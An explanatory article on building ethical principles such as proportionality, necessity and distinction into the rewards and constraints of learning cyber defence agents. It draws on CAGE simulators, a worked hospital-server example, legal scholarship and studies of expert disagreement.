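# Encoding ethical principles in the rewards and constraints of learning security agents

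## Learning defenders and the principles they are asked to follow

A security agent is software, or a robot, that chooses and carries out protective actions. On a computer network, those actions include stopping a suspicious program, wiping a machine and rebuilding it from a clean copy, and cutting a server off from the rest of the network. Older systems follow rules that an engineer wrote, but a learning security agent learns through practice, mostly in simulation, when each action is worthwhile. The engineer still shapes the result, mainly through a reward (a number that scores each step of the practice) and through constraints that forbid some behaviour regardless of the score. Most attempts to make such an agent act ethically consist of writing a principle into the reward or the constraints.

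Researchers call the field autonomous cyber defence, and its main appeal is speed. An intrusion can cross a network in minutes, while human analysts must find it in a stream of alerts that are mostly noise. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found no such system in operational use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, still knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses by trial and error. However, scripted playbooks already isolate or rebuild computers without human approval when an alert matches a known pattern. Automatic responses can therefore already do harm, but the evidence about learned responses comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

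### What the agent sees and does

The most relevant simulator here is CAGE 2, the second challenge in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation series. DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, opened it to competitors on 1 April 2022. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe the network as one that supports a factory. Its 13 machines are divided into three zones. The first has five ordinary user computers, the second is an office zone with three servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has four machines that run operations, including the operational server the factory depends on.

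The attacker starts with a foothold on one user computer, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine. It must then find other machines, scan them for weaknesses, break in, gain root access (full administrator control) and disrupt the operational server. The attackers follow fixed scripts. One, B-line, starts with the network layout and goes directly to the operational server, while another, Meander, explores zone by zone. A third, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise when there is no attack.

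At each step the defender picks one action:

- Monitor sweeps the whole network for signs of activity.
- Analyse examines a single machine closely.
- Remove deletes the attacker's programs from a machine, but fails once the attacker has root access there.
- Restore returns a machine to a clean state and works even against root access.
- A decoy is a fake service on a real machine, on which the attacker usually wastes at least two steps.
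- Sleep does nothing.

Eight kinds of decoy bring the number of actions that need a target to eleven. The defender can use each of these on any of 13 machines, so with Monitor and Sleep it has 145 choices per step.

In return, the agent receives only 52 bits of information, four for each machine, according to Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. Some break-ins raise no alarm, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that a simulated user's ordinary activity generates false positives. This gap between the signals and the true state of the network is called partial observability.

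The standard mathematical description of such a problem starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Under partial observability, the agent cannot observe the state directly, so it works from a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the network might be in. Each new signal updates the belief by Bayes' rule. For example, if the agent believes a server is compromised with probability 0.1 and receives an alert that is six times as likely from a compromised server as from a clean one, the odds move from 1:9 to 6:9 and the probability rises to 0.4. Updating the belief exactly is infeasible for a whole network. In *Learning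 Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) report on the order of 10^39 states and approximate the belief with a sample of simulated networks consistent with what the defender has seen so far.

### How trial and error changes the policy

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. In most CAGE 2 defenders, the policy is a neural network. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, adjusts the network to maximize, on average, the total reward over an episode, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T.

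Le and Stadler use proximal policy optimisation, the most common algorithm among the competition entries. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, choosing actions at random according to its probabilities. The algorithm then adds up the reward that followed each action and compares it with the reward expected from that situation. It makes an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. It also limits the size of each change so that a few lucky episodes cannot alter the policy too much. Le and Stadler repeat this process 400 times, with 100 episodes of 100 steps in each round, for a total of four million decisions in one training run.

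During those four million decisions, the agent gets a number but no explanation of why a restoration was a bad idea. Anything the designer cares about but did not include in that number or in a constraint affects what the agent learns only by accident.

### The standard reward

Kiely and colleagues give the CAGE 2 reward as a sum of four penalties, calculated at every step:

reward = −0.1 × (ordinary machines held − 1) − (servers held) − (1 if the defender restores) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

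"Held" means that the attacker has root access. The 1 inside the first bracket excludes the attacker's starting foothold, which is not the defender's fault. The best possible total is zero. Suppose the attacker holds the foothold, two more user computers and the operational server, and disrupts that server in the same step in which the defender restores another machine. The reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 − 10 = −12.2. By comparison, the best defender that Le and Stadler trained lost 12.82 points on average over 100 steps against B-line.

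The reward already penalizes service disruption twice, with a penalty of 10 for disruption by the attacker and 1 for disruption by the defender. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains the second penalty as a stand-in for the damage that an interruption does in a working system, and Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, equate a restoration with one step of lost service. A standard learned defender therefore takes some account of the harm its own actions do. The penalty has a visible effect. Almost every competition entry scored exactly zero against the Sleep attacker, which is possible only if the agent never restored a machine.

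The penalty for restoring a machine is still crude. Bates and colleagues explain that one restoration is penalized as much as leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, or a user computer for ten. The penalty is the same for every machine, however many people are using it at the time. No other defensive action is penalized, including Remove, although killing a process on a real machine can interrupt legitimate work.

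The total also doesn't show how the defender earned it. Kiely and colleagues counted the actions of three of the strongest entries, which had similar scores, and found that two relied on decoys while the third mostly analysed machines and removed what it found. A loss of 12 points could come from twelve restorations with hardly any intrusion, or from an attacker holding a server for twelve steps, and these would affect the network's users quite differently.

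It is also somewhat unclear exactly what the reward counts in the field's most popular benchmark, because two careful readings of it differ. Le and Stadler, who worked from the source code and experiments as well as the documentation, report that the penalty starts with any break-in, including one that gives only ordinary user access. They also report a penalty of a full point for each compromised machine in the operational zone, whereas Bates and colleagues list 0.1 for an operational host.

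The later CAGE 4 challenge comes closer to counting harm to people. Its defenders lose points when simulated users cannot access the resources they need, as *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes. But Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation. It deducts the point even when it discards the Restore because the agent is still busy with its previous action, in which case no user loses service. The penalty therefore tracks harm only when the Restore takes effect. It made up 41.4% of the total loss at the published setting for KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use as a reference.

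### Proportionality, necessity and distinction

The experts Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted autonomous defenders to log their decisions. People can use such logs to show afterwards that the defenders' actions were lawful and proportionate. These terms come from older settings where people are allowed to do harm for protection, chiefly war, self-defence and policing, and three principles recur.

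Proportionality requires that the harm done by a response not be excessive relative to what justifies it. The exact test varies by field of law, but it always compares the harm with the justification. A response can therefore do serious damage and still be proportionate if the threat is grave enough, and even a mild response can be disproportionate if there is almost no threat.

Necessity permits a harmful response only if no less harmful available action would work. A CAGE 2 defender violates this principle if it restores a machine when Remove would have worked, however serious the intrusion was. A necessary response can still be disproportionate. If nuisance adware infects a clinic's only appointment server and removing it requires shutting the server down for at least a day, the shutdown is necessary to remove the adware but far out of proportion to the harm the adware causes.

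Distinction allows harmful action only against legitimate targets, never against civilians or bystanders. On a network, the obvious legitimate targets are the attacker's programs, sessions and accounts, but attackers rarely work from their own machines. Lohn and colleagues cite a NATO research group whose imagined agents would find enemy malware and "destroy or degrade" it, and that malware may well be running on an innocent party's computer. Distinction governs what an action aims at, while proportionality limits collateral harm, which is harm that spills over onto people or systems other than the attacker.

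### Who a purely defensive action can harm

An agent that never leaves its own network and never strikes back can still hurt people, starting with those it protects. Rebuilding a machine may erase the user's work since the last backup, and isolating a server stops the work of everyone who relies on it. Rice and colleagues note that isolating, removing and restoring each do some harm whether or not the machine was compromised, so responding to a false alarm does the same harm with no benefit.

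A learning defender's actions can also harm people whose only connection with the network's owner is using a service. Customers may be unable to reach a payment page. Many households or offices can share one internet address, so blocking it because of a single infected laptop cuts off everyone else who uses it. An agent that mistakes a login from an unusual place for a thief's can lock the real user out of the account. Close monitoring doesn't interrupt service, but it may expose private messages to inspection.

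A security agent can also cause harm by not acting. Mujtaba and colleagues describe an agent that leaves a compromised machine running to spare its users the downtime, which raises the risk of a data leak. Whichever option the agent chooses, some of the harm falls on people who had no say. An instruction to "do no harm" would therefore not help the agent choose, and a designer has to state how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another.

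### A hospital records server

A small case makes the choice concrete, and later sections use it again. Its numbers are inventions, picked to keep the arithmetic short.

An alert concerns a hospital's records server, which is compromised with probability p. An intrusion left alone causes 40 units of harm, counting both stolen records and disrupted treatment. The agent has three options. Monitoring causes no harm itself but doesn't stop any intrusions. Removing the suspect process causes 1 unit of harm, because it interrupts some staff, and stops 60% of intrusions. Isolating the server causes 8 units, because wards lose access to patient records, and stops 95%.

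The expected total harm of an action is the harm it causes directly plus the harm from intrusions it fails to stop. Removal lets 40% of intrusions through, so its expected harm is 1 + 0.4 × 40p, or 1 + 16p. Isolation lets 5% through, so its expected harm is 8 + 0.05 × 40p, or 8 + 2p.

| Action | Expected total harm | p = 0.02 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 40p | 0.8 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
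| Remove | 1 + 16p | 1.32 | 5.8 | 9 | 13.8 |
| Isolate | 8 + 2p | 8.04 | 8.6 | 9 | 9.6 |

Removal is better than monitoring once p exceeds 1/24, or about 0.04. Isolation is better than removal only when 8 + 2p is less than 1 + 16p, or when p exceeds 0.5. In the terms used above, this is a single-step decision problem and p is the agent's belief. If the reward were simply the negative of the harm, a well-trained agent would learn to monitor when p is below about 0.04, remove when p is between there and 0.5, and isolate when p is above 0.5.

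Such a policy minimizes expected harm, but it will still quite often shut wards out of their records unnecessarily. At p = 0.6, isolation has the lowest expected harm, 9.2 units against 10.6 for removal, but the server is clean in four out of ten such cases.

The range of probabilities in which the agent isolates the server also depends heavily on c, the penalty the designer assigns to isolation. Isolation beats removal when p exceeds (c − 1)/14, which is 0.5 when c is 8. If the designer set c to 1, the same as the penalty for removal, isolation would beat removal at every probability above zero, and the agent would only ever monitor (below 1/38, or about 0.03) or isolate. If c were 15 or more, isolation would never beat removal, even if the intrusion were certain.

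CAGE 2 is no guide to setting c because its defender cannot isolate a machine. In Yawning Titan, another simulator for training network defenders, the defender can. A reward function published with Yawning Titan subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it. Bates and colleagues looked for the reasoning behind the function's values, found no clear justification for their size, and called them arbitrary.

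## Why ethical principles do not translate directly into formulas

In the hospital example, the agent's choice between removing a process and isolating the server depended on c, the penalty for isolation, and nothing in the published simulators justifies any particular value. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, doubts that anyone can yet derive such a value from the principle of proportionality. He is an international lawyer writing about states that defend themselves against armed attack, and he argues that necessity and proportionality depend on ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive", whose meaning shifts with the circumstances. The law of self-defence contains no number that could be programmed as easily as a speed limit, and Roscini finds it unclear whether software could weigh the need to stop an attack against the effects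 of stopping it. Most of the difficulties he describes also arise for a hospital server.

### Several legal tests under one name

In armed conflict, an attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers apply this test to each attack separately. A different test governs whether and how far a state may use force in self-defence. As Roscini explains, lawyers apply that test to the defensive response as a whole and also count damage to soldiers and military equipment. A strike can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

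Lawyers also disagree about what self-defence requires. On a quantitative reading, the damage from the response must roughly match the damage from the attack. The International Court of Justice seemed to reason this way in 2003, when it found that the United States had acted disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels after a mine damaged one American warship without killing anyone. Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the response with its purpose, which is to stop the attack. Roscini argues that strict matching could deprive a state of the only defence that works. He still treats the amount of damage as evidence that a response has gone beyond defence.

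A countermeasure is an act short of force that would normally break a state's obligation to another state, but is allowed because the other state broke an obligation first. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, wrote in 2001 that countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, emphasizes their aim, which is to persuade the other state to meet its obligations again.

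Human rights law has a longer test, which the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer sets out in a comment published with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*. A measure that restricts someone's rights must have a proper purpose and be capable of advancing it (suitability). There must be no less restrictive alternative (necessity), and the benefit must outweigh the harm to the person's rights (balancing).

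Only the human rights test comes close to governing ordinary hospitals, mainly public ones. The other tests matter because designers borrow the word "proportionate" from them. The tests give different answers when applied to the server. Isolating it causes 8 units of harm and prevents an average of 38p units (95% of 40p). The table shows five ways to turn "proportionate" into a condition. The factor of two in two of the rows is invented, like the example's other numbers.

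| Reading of "proportionate" | Condition | When the agent may isolate |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is at most twice what isolation prevents | 8 ≤ 76p | p of at least 0.11 |
| The harm is no greater than what isolation prevents | 8 ≤ 38p | p of at least 0.21 |
| Isolation prevents at least twice the harm it does | 16 ≤ 38p | p of at least 0.42 |
| The extra harm over removal is no greater than the extra harm prevented | 7 ≤ 14p | p of at least 0.5 |
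| The harm is no greater than the attacker has done so far | 8 ≤ damage so far | after 8 units of damage |

The first row is closest to the law of armed conflict, which forbids only excessive harm. The third resembles Kremnitzer's stricter proposed rule for war, which requires the expected advantage to significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people. The fourth gives the same threshold as minimizing expected harm. The last row is the quantitative reading of self-defence, and it would make the agent wait while the attacker copied records.

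Necessity is no easier to define. Isolation is necessary only if removal, which stops 60% of intrusions, wouldn't "work", and the principle doesn't specify what counts as working. Isolation is always necessary if removal has to stop as many intrusions as isolation does, but never necessary if removal only has to succeed more often than not.

Designers must also decide what counts as one response. Suppose the agent isolates the server five times in a night, each time for a reason that would justify a single isolation. The wards then lose 40 units, as much as they would have lost in an intrusion. Checking each action separately would miss this, whereas the self-defence test requires adding the harms together.

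### Quantities without a common unit

The example measured every harm in the same units. The 40 units for an intrusion combined stolen records with disrupted treatment, so setting that figure meant assuming a rate of exchange between privacy and medical care. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both. A hospital can count exposed records and postponed operations, but those counts don't determine how many exposed records are as bad as one postponed operation.

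The rate of exchange changes what the agent does. If an intrusion causes H units of harm, the expected harm is 1 + 0.4Hp for removal and 8 + 0.05Hp for isolation, so isolation is better once p exceeds 20/H. Suppose half of the original 40 units represents stolen records. A designer who thinks privacy deserves half that weight would set H to 30, and the agent would isolate the server when p exceeds 0.67. A designer who thinks privacy deserves twice that weight would set H to 60, which lowers the threshold to 0.33. The designers agree on every fact, but given the same alert with p at 0.5, the second agent would cut the wards off and the first would not.

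Rational choice may still be possible here. Hospital managers regularly trade privacy against convenience of care, and any consistent pattern of choices implies some rate of exchange. A designer could estimate that rate and use it. However, it would only describe how certain people chose, and other people's choices would imply a different rate. A strict ranking needs no rate, but if treatment always comes first and privacy only breaks ties, a one-minute delay for one patient outweighs the theft of every record in the hospital.

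As a partial remedy in war, Kremnitzer suggests that commanders express military advantage as lives saved where they can, so that both sides of the comparison are measured in lives. Kremnitzer also suggests they ask what loss among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. The hospital could likewise express both kinds of disruption as hours of delayed treatment. That would help with part of the comparison but would still leave out the stolen records.

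Roscini concedes in a footnote that weighing is less of a problem under the quantitative reading of self-defence, which compares damage with damage. He rejects that reading, however, and a programmer who chose it because it was easy to calculate would be encoding a test that most scholars consider wrong.

### Facts the agent cannot observe

Roscini acknowledges that AI has advantages in gathering and using facts. It can search far more data than a human staff, forecast whether an attack will come or recur, and help estimate whether milder measures would be enough. It can predict the damage from different weapons and where civilians are likely to be. It can also work at the speed of a cyber attack, without anger or pride. Roscini suggests that AI could raise the legal standard of care, because the law judges a state by the information reasonably available to it, and AI would make more information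 available.

These advantages depend on good data, and Roscini thinks good data on self-defence are scarce. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances vary so much that one case may be of little help in judging another. An attacker can also deceive the system with forged network addresses, a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers) or corrupted training data. Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, apparently produced false positives in 10% of cases during testing. The shortage of precedents is less serious for network defence, where alerts are common and simulators can produce millions of practice steps. Deception is at least as serious there, because intruders try to hide.

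A network defender also lacks some facts because no alert contains them. None of the 52 bits available to a CAGE 2 agent identifies the attacker, the owner of a machine or the people who depend on it. Whether an agent needs these facts depends on the action. The hospital can isolate its own server without knowing who is attacking, but an agent that wants to disable a machine outside the network can't respect the principle of distinction without knowing who owns it.

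For isolation, the crucial missing fact is what depends on the server. Suppose that isolation causes 3 units of harm on nine days out of ten, because the wards can use paper notes, and 53 on the tenth, because surgeons are relying on the records. The average is still 8. An agent given only the average isolates the server whenever p exceeds 0.5, including on surgery days. If it were also given the type of day, it would isolate above 0.14 on ordinary days and never on surgery days. At p = 0.6, this would cut the average expected harm from 9.2 units to 4.8.

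In principle, a model with partial observability can handle such cases, because the agent's belief can assign probabilities to surgery schedules as well as to intrusions. The designer still has to know that the schedule matters and give the agent some signal of it. Connecting the agent to the hospital's surgical schedule would help, but it would also expose patient information to the software, a small privacy harm.

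People don't handle missing facts neutrally. Danielson et al. (2024) ran five studies with 2,204 participants on whether people would endorse a bombing that would also kill an unidentified bystander. Andrew Vonasch, one of the researchers, explains in Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* that people tend to assume the bystander is an enemy combatant. A designer similarly has to decide what an agent should assume about a machine whose owner it can't identify.

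### Disagreement about what to encode

The designer also has to choose which moral theory to follow, and better data would not settle that choice. The hospital calculation was consequentialist, so it scored each action only by its expected results. It gave the same weight to harm the agent causes by cutting off the wards as to an equal amount of harm an attacker causes because the agent did not act.

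Duty-based theories usually hold that people have stronger duties not to inflict harm than to prevent others from inflicting it. A formula could represent this by giving double weight to harm the agent inflicts. Removal then scores 2 + 16p and isolation 16 + 2p. The two are equal only when p is 1, so isolation would never beat removal, even if the agent were certain of an intrusion. Many defenders of duties would object that this only changes how much a wrong counts, whereas a duty is supposed to rule out certain acts whatever their benefits.

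Enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty, so an agent trained with one will break the rule when doing so increases its total reward. An absolute prohibition therefore needs some kind of constraint. But if the agent must never harm patients, it cannot isolate a hospital server or remove a process from it, because either action could harm them, and so it can only monitor the server.

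Intention is also hard to encode. Statman and colleagues trace the rules on civilian harm in war to the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming people deliberately but can allow harm that is a side effect of a legitimate act. Disruption on the wards is a side effect of isolating the server. But if the agent left real patient records exposed as bait to study the intruder, it would be harming patients deliberately, because it would be using their loss of privacy as a means. A standard reward function takes states and actions as inputs, not the purpose of an action, so the designer would have to anticipate the baiting strategy and penalize it specifically.

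Virtue ethics is even harder to express as a formula, because it starts from the decision-maker's character and provides no quantity to add up. *In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) turns to virtue ethics after concluding that proportionality gives soldiers little practical guidance. A designer could train an agent to imitate administrators known for good judgement, but someone would have to choose the administrators. Some researchers combine several ethical theories in one agent, using methods discussed later with the reward terms.

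### How far experts agree

If experts reached similar verdicts despite these difficulties, a designer could copy the verdicts without settling the theory. Proportionality requires a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. In an article by CFHU, the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says he and his colleagues had expected that experts could help find this coefficient.

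The philosopher Daniel Statman and four colleagues tested the idea in an experiment, published as *Unreliable Protection* in the *European Journal of International Law* (2020). They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a relatively small airbase. The descriptions stated that there was no less deadly way to gain the advantage, so participants did not have to judge whether the attacks were necessary. Participants who considered a target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths they specified. They could also decline to answer.

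The experts understood the principle in the abstract. The public spread its answers fairly evenly across the three substantive options, while academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes. Both expert groups also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle requires.

The experts did not agree on how many. For the headquarters, the academics' median answer was 125 deaths, but a quarter of them said 50 or fewer and a quarter said 500 or more. The officers' median was 50. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the gap between the officers' lower and upper quartiles was 183 deaths, more than three times their median. Statman and colleagues proposed that a group was reasonably consistent if this gap was no larger than the median. No expert group met that standard for either target, even when the researchers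 separated Americans from the rest. The gap divided by the median ranged from 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same target.

Irrelevant details also influenced the academics. Some participants first read a version in which the attack would kill 30 civilians, and this number affected the answers of academics and the public. The order of the two targets affected the academics too. The researchers found no significant bias among the officers.

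The experiment provides only limited evidence about the principle itself. The comparison for the headquarters uses only 361 numerical answers across all three groups. Kremnitzer also points out that participants may have valued the headquarters differently, in which case two people with the same coefficient would give different numbers. He attributes the rest of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule and to moral intuitions that range from refusing all killing of civilians to accepting any number of civilian deaths for a large enough gain. More detailed scenarios might have reduced the disagreement about the headquarters' value, but probably not the differences in moral intuition.

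Another experiment, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon, supports the same conclusion. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's summary, 331 practising lawyers and legal academics each judged one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing. The versions combined four levels of importance for the goal with four levels of harm to rights. The experts answered a question on each step of the human rights test and then rated the plan. They rated it more favourably when the goal was more important and less favourably when the harm was greater. Their judgments also varied with their politics. Even without the most extreme respondents, the average probability of finding a plan proportionate was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% among centrists and 52.1% among doves. Changes in the facts seemed to affect hawks and doves about equally, which suggests that they started from different positions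 and adjusted in similar ways. The link with politics is a correlation, because researchers cannot assign political views at random.

Neither experiment asked about computers, and people may agree more readily about network outages than about deaths. But a comparable spread would change how the agent behaves in the hospital. The academics' quartiles for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten. A similar spread centred roughly on the original isolation penalty of 8 would run from 2.5 to 25. If reasonable people's values covered that range, the agent would isolate the server whenever p exceeded 0.11 under the lowest penalty and would never isolate it under the highest.

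### Human inconsistency and precautions

These findings also support a defense of the programmer. If trained lawyers and officers can't agree on what is excessive, it seems unfair to fault software for not capturing a correct answer. A formula would at least treat identical cases the same way, and people could inspect and dispute its coefficient.

The reply is right that inconsistency alone is no reason to prefer human judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular coefficient. Scale also matters, because a doctor or administrator with odd priorities affects one hospital, while the same priorities in a widely used product would affect every hospital that installed it. Roscini adds that emotion and experience sometimes improve decisions, citing the Soviet submarine officer who overruled the firing of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. But he does not think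 that putting a person in charge solves the problem, because people with little time tend to approve whatever the machine recommends.

Margulies takes a different route. He accepts that autonomous cyber agents lack contextual judgement, that small changes in their inputs can produce arbitrary changes in their decisions, and that their reasoning can be impossible to explain. But he also thinks that states need their speed. His solution is to require every feasible precaution around the agent, in four categories:

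- Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's network before any attack, since there may be no time afterwards. Margulies considers espionage a duty here where it is feasible.
- Coordination means that the agent relies on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often with another system watching it.
- Repair means helping to fix the damage a response causes, including damage to third countries, for example by supplying a software patch.
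- Review means regularly checking how the agent performs in the field.

A state that takes these precautions would receive a limited safe harbour, which Margulies calls a margin of appreciation. This would excuse some effects that would otherwise violate proportionality in self-defence or countermeasures. In armed conflict, the precautions would satisfy only the separate duty to take precautions. Margulies acknowledges that they won't ensure proportionality in every case.

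In the hospital, the precautions would help considerably with missing facts. Reconnaissance would mean finding out beforehand which wards depend on the server, which doesn't require spying. Coordination could add a second detector. Suppose this detector is four times as likely to sound an alarm for a compromised server as for a clean one, and four times as likely to stay silent for a clean server as for a compromised one. An initial p of 0.6 would then rise to 0.86 if the alarm sounded and fall to 0.27 if it didn't. The agent would isolate the server in the first case and only remove the process in the second. Repair might mean keeping a backup copy of the records that the wards can read within minutes. If that cut the harm of isolation from 8 units to 3, isolation would be better than removal whenever p was above 0.14. Review would show how often the agent had isolated a clean server.

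Someone must still decide how much a stolen record matters compared with a delayed operation, and reviewers who disagree about that will interpret the same log differently. "Feasible" also raises the same problem as "reasonable", because a hospital can always buy another detector or a faster backup and must decide when the cost is too high. An agent also can't use the safe harbour's margin of appreciation until someone specifies how much excess harm it covers, which requires another coefficient.

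The legal basis is also uncertain. Margulies presents the substantive duty of precaution outside armed conflict as an emerging rule, not settled law. Roscini cites the International Court of Justice's finding that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is strict and objective and leaves no "measure of discretion". The two positions don't directly conflict, because the court was discussing necessity and Margulies wants leeway on proportionality. But Roscini regards the two requirements as inseparable, and on that view it is hard to be strict about one and lenient about the other.

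Amichai Cohen, a law professor who replied to Statman and colleagues, would go further than Margulies and stop treating proportionality as a search for a number. He reads it as a set of duties to gather intelligence, plan, warn civilians, leave the decision to the best-informed officer and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of disproportionate harm, the defendant had failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because casualties were too high. This suggests that courts can enforce procedures more easily than casualty limits. But courts judge after the event, and an agent that has followed every procedure still has to choose an action.

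Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan keep a smaller role for the comparison, observing that experts agree in extreme cases, where the expected harm is either tiny or enormous compared with the gain. At the hospital, few people would defend isolating the server at p = 0.02, which does 8 units of harm to the wards to prevent an average of 0.76, or object to removing a process at p = 0.8, which does 1 unit of harm and prevents an average of 19.2. A designer could encode verdicts like these with some confidence. For the large range in between, the two researchers consider a policy of holding back when in doubt, but warn that this has moral drawbacks too. At p = 0.3, for example, only monitoring the server leads to about twice as much expected harm as removing the process.

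## Attempts to calculate proportionality

Experts agree about proportionality only in extreme cases, but a security agent also has to act in the cases in between. Several researchers have still written programs to assess proportionality, for use in armed robots, software that advises military planners, and automatic responses to network intrusions. Each program depends on a number or a table that someone chose beforehand.

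### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticists Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology described what they called an ethical governor. It sits between the part of an armed robot that decides to fire and the weapons, where it can change or suppress an attack the robot has proposed. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor is an early example of blocking actions at run time, which a later section covers, but it also contains a procedure for judging proportionality. It works in a fixed order:

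1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation stops the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. The robot may fire only if at least one rule requires it to, such as a rule that it must engage enemy convoys.
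4. It searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, rules out every position that would break a prohibition, and picks the remaining position with the least expected death and damage. If the harm is still too high given the military necessity of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

The algorithm expresses the proportionality judgement as "too high given military necessity" but doesn't define the phrase. The prototype instead looks up the answer in a table of values that its designers described as purely hypothetical.

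| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The table doesn't specify how many deaths separate "low" from "medium". At level 5 it sets no limit, so no amount of civilian harm would count as excessive.

A demonstration with a simulated drone shows how much these labels matter. The drone finds an enemy convoy surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. Targets on this mission have a necessity of 2. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. At level 2 the table allows only low collateral damage, so the possible deaths in the taxi must count as low. The designers made that moral judgement when they defined the category, before the search began.

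The order of the search also affects the result. In the prototype's invented statistics, a bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet. The search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, so if it finds an acceptable position for the bomb, it never evaluates the missile. A hospital agent built the same way would first evaluate isolating the server. If 8 units of harm fell within the permitted level, it would cut off the wards without checking whether removing the suspect process would work nearly as well.

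The governor also depends on the robot's perception system to identify each target and report how certain the identification is. People set the required level of certainty before the mission. The designers called accurate target discrimination a major assumption, though they believed it was ultimately possible. If the perception system identified a bus as a military truck with high certainty, the governor could follow every step correctly and still approve an attack on civilians. An agent on a network faces the same problem when an intruder makes an uninvolved machine look like the source of an attack.

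### Learning the verdict from 54 cases

The governor's designers wrote its table by hand. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) instead trains an agent by trial and error to classify planned attacks as proportionate or disproportionate. The agent gives advice but doesn't control a weapon.

The agent receives four facts about the attack. Injury to civilians, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives 54 possible states. The agent answers "proportional" or "disproportional". The reward is +10 if the answer matches an expert rule and −10 if it doesn't. Maathuis trained one version in which injury meant only physical injury and another in which it included psychological harm.

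Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for each state s and answer a, or 108 values in this case. After each answer, it updates the value as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the two possible answers in that state. The learning rate α controls the size of each change, and γ, which is 0.9, controls how much future rewards count.

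This formula is useful when an action affects what happens next, as when isolating a server stops an intruder from spreading. In Maathuis's model, the agent's answer affects only the reward, because the program draws every state with equal probability. An agent that always answers correctly earns 10 points per step, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The correct answer in any state is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, and the wrong one is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80. The difference of 20 comes only from the immediate reward, so the agent is memorizing 54 answers.

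*Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) applies two other algorithms to the same task. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates each value using the answer the agent actually gives next rather than the best available one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the method common among CAGE 2 defenders.

| Algorithm | Accuracy with physical harm only | Accuracy with psychological harm included |
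|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

SARSA did worse than a coin toss and worse than an agent that always answers "proportional", which would be right in 63% of states in the first version and 59% in the second. Maathuis attributes this poor performance to biased updates and insufficient exploration.

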